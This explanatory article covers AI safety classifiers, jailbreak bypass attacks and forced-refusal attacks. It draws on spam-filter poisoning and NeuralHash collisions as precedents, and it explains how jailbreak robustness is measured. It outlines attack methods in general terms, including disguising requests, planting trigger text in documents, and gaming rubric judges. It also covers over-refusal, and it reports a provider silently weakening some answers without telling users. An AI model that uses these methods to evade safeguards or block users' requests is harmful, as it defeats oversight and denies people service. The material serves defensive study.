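# Attacks that get past AI safety filters and attacks that make them block harmless content

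## What does a guardrail classifier do, and what two errors can it make?

A safeguard is any mechanism in an AI service that can stop a response. Companies that offer assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude use safeguards to keep the assistants from helping with weapons, malware and other harmful work. Some safeguards are guardrail classifiers, which are separate models that label a request, document, answer or action as allowed or not allowed. Others are trained refusals, in which the assistant itself declines because its developer trained it to.

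In a bypass attack, better known as a jailbreak, an attacker tries to get harmful content past a safeguard. In a forced-refusal attack, the attacker tries to make the safeguard block harmless content, usually to deny someone else the service. Both attacks provoke errors that safeguards sometimes make even when no one is attacking them.

### One request, from prompt to outcome

When a user types a question about a medicine into a chat window, an input classifier may screen it first. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) presents a design in which this check runs before the assistant starts processing the prompt and typically has less than 50 milliseconds to finish. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) uses the simplest arrangement in its tests. The service passes the question to the assistant unless the classifier judges it unsafe, in which case the service returns a standard refusal. *SoK* (Wang,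 Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, defines the mechanism similarly, as a check that returns "allow" or "block" for a prompt, an answer or the model's internal signals.

The assistant then either answers the question or declines it. It generates the text of a refusal itself, without a classifier, so an operator has no separate score or threshold to adjust.

An output classifier checks the answer, often while the assistant is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two Anthropic systems. The older one paired an input classifier with an output classifier that saw only the answer, and testers found answers that looked harmless without the question. The newer one uses an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then keeps scoring the answer together with the prompt.

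Running a large classifier over all traffic takes a lot of computation, so the production version works in two stages. First, a linear probe scores every exchange by applying a simple formula to the numbers that the assistant computes internally as it generates text, which adds almost no computation. A larger classifier examines the exchange only if the probe's score passes a threshold. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two tiers, but that its first tier only checks whether the content belongs to a sensitive topic such as biology.

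Most requests get an ordinary answer. When a classifier blocks one, the result depends on the service and on when the classifier acts. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for developers who connect their software to Claude, a request refused before any output returns a technically successful response that has no content but includes a refusal marker and usually a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio". Monitoring that counts only server errors will therefore miss these refusals. A classifier can also cut an answer off partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment.

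A hand-over to a weaker model is the milder outcome. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, the service can send the same request to a less capable Claude model and tell the user about the switch. According to the documentation for the evaluation tool of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, this happens only when a classifier declines the request, not when Fable 5 itself declines. For developers who have switched the feature on, Anthropic's system also sends later requests in the conversation straight to the model that took over, for about an hour, so a single classifier decision can affect many turns.

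*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a step in which Claude, right after responding, labels the conversation and gives it a priority score for human review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* adds that users do not see these labels and that the labels do not block anything by themselves. Self-assessment is neither a guardrail classifier nor a safeguard in the sense above, because the assistant does the classifying rather than a separate model, and because it cannot stop a response.

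According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic at first weakened Fable 5's responses to certain questions about language-model research without telling the people who asked. After two days, on 10 June 2026, it replaced this practice with visible notices. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users can hardly report a false block of this sort because they see no refusal.

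Trained refusals and classifiers work differently, but the difference matters less to attackers and their targets. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, call the two distinct but say that both reach the developer's software under the same refusal marker. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, however, the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, so the labelling may have changed or the guides may be inconsistent. Either way, the user gets no answer, which is all that a forced-refusal attacker wants. A bypass attacker has to defeat both mechanisms. Wang and colleagues state that a jailbreak succeeds only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the assistant still produces the harmful content.

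### How a score becomes a verdict

A guardrail classifier's label, "allowed" or "not allowed", is usually based on a numerical score. Llama Guard, a family of guardrail models from Meta, generates "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a word or piece of a word). *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for local language use, derives the score from the probability that the model assigned to that token. Software normally reports the logarithm of this probability, so a value of −0.11 for "unsafe" means a probability of exp(−0.11), or about 0.90.

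The threshold is the score above which the classifier blocks a request. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 blocks a request that scores 0.90, but one with a threshold of 0.95 allows it. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

An answer that is still in progress needs a running score. The probe of Cunningham and colleagues computes, at each token *t*,

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

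where ψ_t stands for the assistant's internal activations at that point, W and b are values learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. One odd token can produce a spike in this score. To keep a spike from stopping a harmless answer, the researchers average the raw values over 16 tokens during training and use a moving average in service. For an exchange that the probe escalates, the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the larger classifier.

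Smoothing matters because a single score above the threshold is enough to end the answer, and a long harmless answer offers many chances for one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that received answers one sentence at a time and stopped each at the first score above the threshold. It interrupted 95.0% of the harmful answers and 28.5% of the benign ones. That threshold favoured early interception, and a service with a strict limit on false blocks would choose a higher one and catch fewer harmful answers.

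Developers often decide how many refusals they can tolerate, then set the threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. That rate may not hold after launch. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConformalGuard* that a threshold picked on validation data puts no guaranteed limit on false positives in use. They propose a calibration method that guarantees such a limit. In a phishing test where 2% of the emails were malicious, it removed 25 needless reviews per 10,000 emails. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means that future legitimate inputs come from the same mix as the ones used for calibration. Someone who writes harmless text to set off the filter breaks that assumption.

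### Misses, false blocks and base rates

A miss, or false negative, is harmful content that the safeguard lets through. A false block, or false positive, is harmless content that it stops. Two rates describe how often each happens:

- The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier stops. The share it misses is 1 minus this rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier stops.

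Because the first rate counts only harmful items and the second only harmless ones, neither can be worked out from the other. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries, but its false-positive rate was close to zero. By contrast, *COGNIT-Guard* reports that a classifier with no training for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal questions (35.71%). Its errors suggest that it was reacting to alarming keywords, which are hard to avoid when asking whether an act is a crime. When no attacker is present, researchers call such false blocks over-refusal, and they have benchmarks for it.

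What counts as an error also depends on where the operator draws the line. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic accepted the many false positives it expected because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, and in its tests biology hand-overs fell by about 85%. That figure counts all biology hand-overs, so it does not show how many were mistakes. A user who was blocked when asking for help with a lab result could not have told whether the classifier had misjudged the question or followed the policy.

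Putting several checks in a row lets less harmful content through but blocks more harmless content, because all content has to pass every check to reach the user. If three checks each wrongly stop 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they stop 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. A two-stage system avoids some of this increase because its first stage passes suspicious exchanges to the second instead of refusing them.

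Even a low false-positive rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes, because harmful requests are rare. For example, a hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 (false blocks) | 989,010 | 999,000 |
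| All requests | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,940 blocks, 9,990 are errors, which is about 91%. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

share of blocks that are errors = FPR × (1 − π) / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

Catching more of the harmful requests barely lowers the share of blocks that are mistakes, which would still be about 91% if the classifier caught all 1,000. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% helps far more. It reduces false blocks to 999, or about 51% of all blocks.

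Anthropic's production figure is well below the rates in this example. A system that flags 0.05% of queries flags 500 in a million, including both correct and mistaken flags. If nearly all the traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate on that traffic cannot be much above 0.05%. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful queries the system misses, and it describes ordinary users, not people who are trying to cause blocks.

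The harm from a false positive depends on what the service does next. Self-assessment on Fable 5 has a false-positive rate of 1%, the same as the invented classifier, so a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 flags. Those flags go to a review process that can sort them by priority, and the users keep their answers. (Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment flags 78% of what a stronger classifier flags. This is not strictly a true-positive rate, because the comparison is with another classifier.) A false block denies the user an answer and can also cost money. Anthropic bills for refusals before any output in a few categories where it measures few false positives, including biology as of September 2026, so a customer whose harmless request is blocked in one of those categories pays for an empty response.

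### Text that the user did not write

A request to an assistant usually contains more than the message the user typed. The service joins that message to the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, uploaded files, web pages, documents retrieved from a database and the results of any tools the assistant has used. Many people may have written parts of that text, and the user may never have seen most of it.

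Guardrails also check text the user didn't write. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers review everything the model reads, including memory, search results, files and content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services. A hand-over can therefore result from "content you didn't type". Classifiers check this widely because a document can contain a harmful instruction as easily as a message can. But this also means that someone else's text can get a user's harmless request blocked. For example, if someone asks for a summary of a hotel's web page and a passage on it resembles a request for malware, the classifier may stop the whole exchange.

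Such text can keep causing refusals after the first one because it stays in the conversation history. Anthropic warns developers that refusals will continue until they remove or rephrase the turn that triggered them, or clear the history. The risk is greater when the assistant works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps and reading new material at each one. A single turn can then produce several refusals, for instance from an agent and from the subagents it has started. The cause may take some work to find, because the refusal record that Anthropic documents has fields for a policy area and a short explanation, but none for the passage that triggered the classifier.

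## How do the two kinds of attack differ in attacker, victim and goal?

In a bypass attack, the attacker is usually the user, such as someone asking an assistant for help with malware. In a forced-refusal attack, the attacker is usually someone else, who puts text where the assistant will read it so that it refuses the user's request.

The American standards agency NIST (2025) separates attackers similarly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classifies a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's primary user. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text in a web page, document or other resource that the system will read, and the attack often harms the primary user.

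| | Bypass attack | Forced-refusal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Usually the user | Usually a third party |
| Who is harmed | People who suffer from the misuse, and the provider | The user whose request fails, and the operator of the service |
| Text the attacker controls | The whole prompt, often the whole conversation | A fragment, such as a web page or a document |
| What counts as success | The safeguard allows the exchange and the assistant gives the harmful answer | The safeguard stops a harmless request that it would otherwise allow |
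| What the victim notices | Often nothing until the harm occurs | A refusal, a broken-off answer or a weaker model, with no sign of an attacker |

A bypass attacker sees the result at once. If the assistant refuses, the attacker can reword the request and try again, and one usable answer may be enough. For a third party who plants a passage on a web page to make assistants refuse, any refusal is a success. But this attacker may have to write the passage without knowing what users will ask, and usually can't see whether the assistant refused them.

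As the word "otherwise" in the table indicates, a block counts as a successful attack only if the safeguard would have allowed the request without the attacker's interference. If the safeguard would have blocked it anyway, the block is ordinary over-refusal. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) includes this condition in its definition, which requires the safeguard to allow the request in its normal form and block it after the attacker interferes. A bypass attack succeeds when it produces a harmful answer, so the two success rates count different events and are not directly comparable.

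The victim of a forced refusal knows that something went wrong, but sees the same message that an ordinary classifier mistake would produce. The victim is therefore likely to blame the provider or rephrase the question, even though the question didn't cause the refusal.

A third party can also plant instructions that lead an assistant to send the user's private data elsewhere. If a guardrail is supposed to stop that action, the attacker needs the guardrail to miss it, and the victim is the user. An investigator therefore can't tell from planted text alone which kind of attack is under way. The answer depends on whether the attacker is trying to make the guardrail miss something harmful or block something harmless.

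### Integrity and availability

Security researchers distinguished these two aims long before companies deployed language models. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) set two goals for classifiers such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching whatever the system protects, and the availability goal is to keep them from interfering with normal operation.

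An integrity attack gets bad input accepted, as a false negative. An availability attack gets good input rejected, usually as a false positive. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a virus author who wants a virus to pass the filter, and of an unscrupulous merchant who wants an intrusion detector to block the traffic of a competing web shop. (They say "usually" because an attacker can also deny service by overloading a filter, for instance with images that take a long time to process.)

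Their taxonomy has two further dimensions:

- A causative attack alters the data from which the classifier learns. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and exploits mistakes that the classifier already makes.
- A targeted attack aims at one particular input. An indiscriminate attack aims at a broad class of inputs.

Combined with the distinction between integrity and availability, these distinctions give eight classes of attack. For example, putting a passage on a hotel's web page that makes assistants refuse to summarise that page would be an exploratory, targeted availability attack.

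A forced refusal still counts as an availability attack in NIST's taxonomy, which defines the term as an attack that disrupts other users' access to a system. NIST now puts jailbreaks in an additional category for generative AI, misuse enablement, which covers attempts to get around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system's use. It keeps "integrity violation" for attacks that make a system perform badly at its intended task and serve the attacker instead. The separate category makes sense because a jailbroken assistant does what its user wants, and the harm falls on other people.

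### A spam filter that learned to reject legitimate mail

Most early attacks on spam filters disguised spam so that it would get through. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, instead showed how to make a filter reject legitimate mail. They attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads that learns from mail already labeled as spam or legitimate.

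In their scenario, an organisation trains the filter on everyone's mail and retrains it periodically, for example every week. The attacker can only send emails, which are always correctly labelled as spam when the filter trains on them. But the emails are full of words that also appear in legitimate mail, so the filter comes to treat those words as signs of spam.

SpamBayes first gives each word *w* a raw score between 0 and 1:

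score(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / [N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w)]

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose the set holds 5,000 of each kind, and a word appears in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages, which gives it a score of 0.09. If 101 attack emails all contain the word, its score rises to about 0.83. A more common word, found in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises its score only to about 0.23.

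The filter smooths the word scores, then combines those of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels a message spam above 0.9, legitimate at 0.15 or below, and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues consider an "unsure" label on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a false positive, since users may have to search a second folder for it.

One experiment tested an indiscriminate attack on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron. Each attack email contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts. When attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack emails were so long that the 1% figure understates how much text the attacker had to send. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained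 about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original collection.

The targeted version needs much less text but more knowledge. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who sends a customer spam containing rivals' names and products to keep their bids from reaching the customer. They simulated this with 300 attack emails, a training set of 5,000 messages and 20 target messages. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a target changed its label 60% of the time, but that is only 12 messages, and some of them may have moved to "unsure" rather than to spam.

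Neither of the two defences tested solved the whole problem. The first measured how much each new email harmed the filter's accuracy and dropped the harmful ones from training. It caught every email from the indiscriminate attack and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. However, it couldn't recognise the targeted attack's emails, because their effect would show only on a message that had not yet arrived. The second defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to suit the altered scores. Legitimate mail was no longer labelled as spam, but almost all spam was labelled "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages.

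### An image filter attacked in both directions

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of error on one system, Apple's NeuralHash. NeuralHash turns an image into a 96-bit code, or hash, designed to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. Apple had announced a plan to use it to check photos for known child sexual abuse material as users uploaded them to iCloud. A photo would match if its hash was in a database built from known abuse images.

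The researchers extracted NeuralHash from a Mac computer. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures as a harmless stand-in for the database and ran their attacks on 10,000 other images.

For evasion, the researchers made small changes to an image until its hash changed. This worked on 100% of the images when they could alter any part of the picture, on 99.95% when they altered only edges, and on 98.21% when they altered as few pixels as possible. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the hash's 96 bits changed. That is a low threshold, but the unrestricted attack also succeeded on every image when they required half the bits to change.

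To force a match, the researchers altered images to make their hashes identical to ones in the dog database, and succeeded with 90.81% of the images. This took about 1,190 optimisation steps on average, compared with about five for the unrestricted evasion attack. The two procedures differed in other ways too, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But we should expect a large gap, because an evader can move to any other hash, while a forced match has to agree with a listed hash in all 96 bits.

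The attackers and victims differ as they do in the table. The person who evades the check is hiding their own images. In a forced match, someone sends altered but innocent-looking pictures to another person, whose account the system may then flag. The recipient would notice even less than the victim of a forced refusal, because under the design Apple (2021) published, the user's device could not determine whether a photo had matched.

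Apple planned several checks beyond the first hash match. Its servers could examine matches only after an account passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 images. A second, independent hash would then check the matches to reject pictures that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash, and human reviewers would look at the rest. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), Apple also said that the version people had extracted was not the one it intended to use for detection.

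These are good reasons not to read 90.81% as the chance of framing an innocent person. Struppek and colleagues attacked the hash function and did not test the later checks. But forced matches can do harm even with those checks in place. Struppek and colleagues point out that altered images spread across many devices could produce enough false alarms to overload the detection system, including any people who work in it. Human review would then protect the recipients but take up the reviewers' time.

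Apple withdrew the plan after heavy criticism, though Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, report that NeuralHash is still on its devices for an undisclosed purpose. They also found that an attacker may not always need to alter an image. After computing only about 65,000 hashes (2¹⁶) of face photographs, they had several pairs of visibly different pictures with the same hash, whereas a search would need about 2⁴⁸ hashes if the 96-bit hash were ideal. Apple reproduced their results. These were matches between any two faces in a collection, so they don't show the rate at which innocent photos would match an abuse database. In its own test of that rate, Apple found 3 false matches in 100 million photos.

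### What carries over to language models

In both precedents, a third party uses an ordinary channel, such as email or shared photos, to make a filter act against someone else. Both also show that an attacker can make a filter err far more often than it does in normal use. The spam case is less useful for understanding how attackers cause those errors today.

SpamBayes classifies each email by its own contents, so a contractor who wants a rival's bid blocked has to send spam beforehand that changes the filter through retraining. A deployed language-model classifier normally stays fixed between its developer's updates, but it may classify the attacker's text and the victim's request together as one input. The attacker can then cause a false block by adding text to that input, without changing the classifier.

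In 2010, Barreno and colleagues wrote that exploratory availability attacks on learning systems were uncommon. They suspected that an attacker with no control over training had easier ways to cut off a service. An assistant that reads web pages and documents for a user gives such an attacker a new route, which may be why these attacks are now a practical concern.

The attacks also differ in how long the damage lasts. A poisoned spam filter keeps rejecting legitimate mail from any sender until someone repairs it, while a planted passage affects only the requests that include it, though it can remain in a conversation's history. But developers also retrain guardrail classifiers, and if they used unchecked material from live traffic, attackers could try to poison it and cause lasting damage there too.

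NeuralHash is closer to a deployed classifier because the attack changes the input to a fixed system. But to force a match, an attacker has to produce a hash that is on a list, whereas a classifier blocks anything that scores above its threshold, so an attacker trying to force a refusal has many more ways to succeed. A single false block also denies the user an answer, while Apple's plan required about 30 matches before anyone would look at an account.

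### When a false block lets harmful content through

Some attackers cause a false block so that harmful content goes undetected. Suppose a company's email service asks a language model whether each attachment is malicious. The question is legitimate, and answering it protects people. An attacker sends a malicious attachment containing a passage that resembles a request for help with a weapon. The passage triggers the model's safeguard, which blocks the exchange, so the email service receives no verdict.

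If the safeguard gives no usable verdict, the company's service delivers the malicious attachment if it was built to fail open and holds it back if it was built to fail closed. Malware that carries text meant to provoke refusals can therefore benefit only when the service fails open. But when the service fails closed, anyone who can get the same text into harmless attachments can hold up legitimate mail.

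In the terms of Barreno and colleagues, this is an availability attack on the language model and an integrity attack on the email service. As in other forced refusals, the attacker controls only a fragment of what the model reads, but here the attack achieves what a bypass attacker wants. The recipient may notice nothing, because the refusal goes to software. A refusal usually looks like a safe outcome in a model's records, so a company that counts refusals as harm prevented would count this one too.

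Nelson and colleagues had already described a slower version of the same thing. If a spam filter rejects enough legitimate mail, its users will switch it off or search their spam folders for lost messages. Either way they see more spam, so a spammer can profit from false positives without disguising an advertisement.

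## How is resistance to bypass attacks measured?

A bypass attacker starts with a request that the safeguard would block and looks for a version that the safeguard labels safe and that still gets a useful harmful answer. Wang and colleagues put their two conditions for a successful jailbreak in formal terms. If a guardrail GR checks the prompt P, an attack with the harmful goal G succeeds when

Assess(GR, P) = allow and JUDGE(R, G) = True

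where R is the assistant's response and JUDGE is whatever decides whether R meets the goal. If the guardrail checks the answer instead, R replaces P in the first condition. Assistants generate text partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time, and the attacker wants the prompt with the highest chance of success.

Attackers reword or encode the request, wrap it in a role-play, spread it over several turns, or have software search for a version that works. A heavy disguise may get the request past the filter but make a useful answer harder to get, because it can confuse the assistant too. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect by testing Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The model got 74.2% right when asked plainly, but 49% and 32.3% under two disguises of the kind that had beaten Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

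The pass-guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, and the attack success rate is the share that also produce the harmful answer. If a guardrail lets through 30 of 100 disguised requests and the assistant refuses 20 of those, the pass-guardrail rate is 30% and the attack success rate is at most 10%.

To measure the attack success rate, a tester needs a set of harmful requests, a limit on the attacker's attempts and a judge to decide whether each attack succeeded. Each of these choices can change the measured rate severalfold.

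### The requests

Some harmful questions are much harder to get answered than others. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who introduced Anthropic's first version of the defence in *Constitutional Classifiers*, gave testers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 30 of the testers' reports contained an adequate answer to the easiest question, and only four contained one to the hardest. The researchers recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

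The wording of the attacks also affects the measured success rate. On a sample of the testers' own prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers gave harmful answers about 14% of the time. On a later set of attacks that the researchers assembled from known techniques, an updated version of the same model gave them 86% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had removed from the later set prompts that failed even against a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to help but not to refuse. On the testers' prompts, a helpful-only model gave harmful answers only about 16% of the time, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the safeguards. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for the same prompts against an unprotected model.

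A test with undisguised requests shows whether classifiers recognise restricted tasks, but not whether they would withstand an attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports one such test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 was given five attempts at each of ten multi-stage hacking challenges. With the safeguards for ordinary users, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With those for approved security testers, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The 34 completions are a useful baseline because the model would probably have failed most of the other 16 attempts even without any safeguard.

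Another problem with public benchmarks is that developers may train on them. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a benchmark of about 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts. The company published 500 and kept the rest private. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, compares each model's score under attack with its score in normal use. All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack.

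### The judge

The simplest way to judge whether an attack worked is to search the answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count every answer without one as a successful attack. This method wrongly counts answers that agree to help but contain nothing useful, and it misses answers that open with an apology and then help. Scale AI calls such checks brittle and instead uses a panel of language models to grade each answer against a rubric written for that question.

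Sharma and colleagues also used rubrics. A helpful-only model answered each question, and a language model turned the key information in its answers into a list of points. Another model then counted how many of those points appeared in the answer the attacker obtained. An attack on a question succeeded if its answer scored at least half the helpful-only model's average.

The testers found ways to exploit this judge. Some replaced the harmful question with a harmless-sounding one whose answer shared vocabulary with the rubric. Others got the assistant to write very long answers, which earned points through volume alone. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation, not the classifiers, was the weakest part of their system, and that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than their scores implied.

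Results also depend on the pass mark. When an answer needed only half the detail the helpful-only model gave, nine of 113 reports contained passing answers to more than six of the ten questions. When it needed as much detail as that model gave, no report had more than five passing answers. For their later automated tests, the researchers lowered the required coverage to a quarter of the rubric's topics but added other checks, including one that the answer addressed the original harmful question.

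A fairly accurate judge can distort a low success rate, for the same reason that a fairly accurate classifier produces mostly false blocks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks obtain a useful harmful answer, and the judge correctly counts all 20 as successes but also counts 3% of the other 980. It will report about 49 successes, or 4.9% instead of 2%. A judge that counts no failed attacks as successes but misses half of the real successes will report 1%.

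When someone announces a jailbreak in public, there is no agreed judge of whether it succeeded. For example, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

### The attempt budget

The attempt budget is what the tester allows the attacker to spend, whether in tries, hours or money. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

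1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 7% after 15 independent tries, 39% after 100 and 99% after 1,000. Reports of "0.5%" and "39%" could therefore describe the same safeguard. Real tries are not independent, so the chance will be higher than calculated for someone who learns from each refusal and lower for someone who repeats one bad idea.

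Some publishers now state how many attacks were allowed when they report a result. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for security flaws, launched a public tracker of such results in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in the tracker's indirect prompt injection tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If the attacks were independent, the second figure would correspond to about 17% for a single attack, which sounds far less alarming. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

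Measured resistance also depends on the attackers' skill and tools. In a bounty programme, Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an intermediate version of their system. Participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a single method that worked on all eight target questions. Experts outside the programme did find such methods, using automated tools and substantial effort.

When every attack in a test fails, the number of attacks limits what anyone can conclude. If 1,000 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate for that kind of attack is probably below about 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% would produce 1,000 straight failures only 5% of the time. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of attack.

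### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on requests and answers generated by a language model. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had the model generate examples of each kind. Restricted content included how to purify controlled chemicals, and permitted content included school chemistry. They then translated, paraphrased and disguised the examples so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the content in many forms. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the list and generate new training data.

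They tested two different systems, and the best-known figures come from different ones.

The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got it to answer all ten questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), which the paper reports as "over 3,000". No report answered all ten questions at even half the detail. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to offer it to customers.

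The second system was practical to run, but the researchers tested it only with automated attacks, on questions about chemical weapons. It cut the attack success rate from 86% to below 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and it added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the assistant. The paper therefore supports only the narrower claims that a very strict classifier withstood thousands of hours of human attack and that a practical one withstood a large fixed set of automated attacks.

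Cunningham and colleagues filled much of that gap by having people attack four systems that had all handled real traffic. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning methods that got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail. The table gives each system's computation relative to that of the oldest system.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Added computation |
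|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Four of the 13 methods that beat the oldest system got it to answer all eight questions, and testers needed 27 hours on average to find one. The prototype that withstood the 2025 bounty programme had the same general design as the oldest system but refused far more traffic.

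The last row shows the production system, which attackers tested for about 1,736 hours. They took 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack method drew out answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation.

The reduction in computation is large and well supported, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it rests on so few successful attacks. If the production system were as easy to beat as the oldest one, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their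 rubrics, which should have made attacks easier.

The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

A classifier can also fail because of the software around it. In the 2025 programme, one report appeared to show a complete bypass of the prototype, but the researchers traced it to a bug that sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have found this bug.

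### Four developers under one test

All of those figures come from Anthropic, which also built the systems and chose the questions, rewards and judge. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. Such comparisons can show progress but not which company's safeguards are stronger.

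In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on models from four developers, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The organisation collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques, built software to combine them, and ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts against each model. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these domains.

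| Model | Universal, random search | Universal, expert-guided | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

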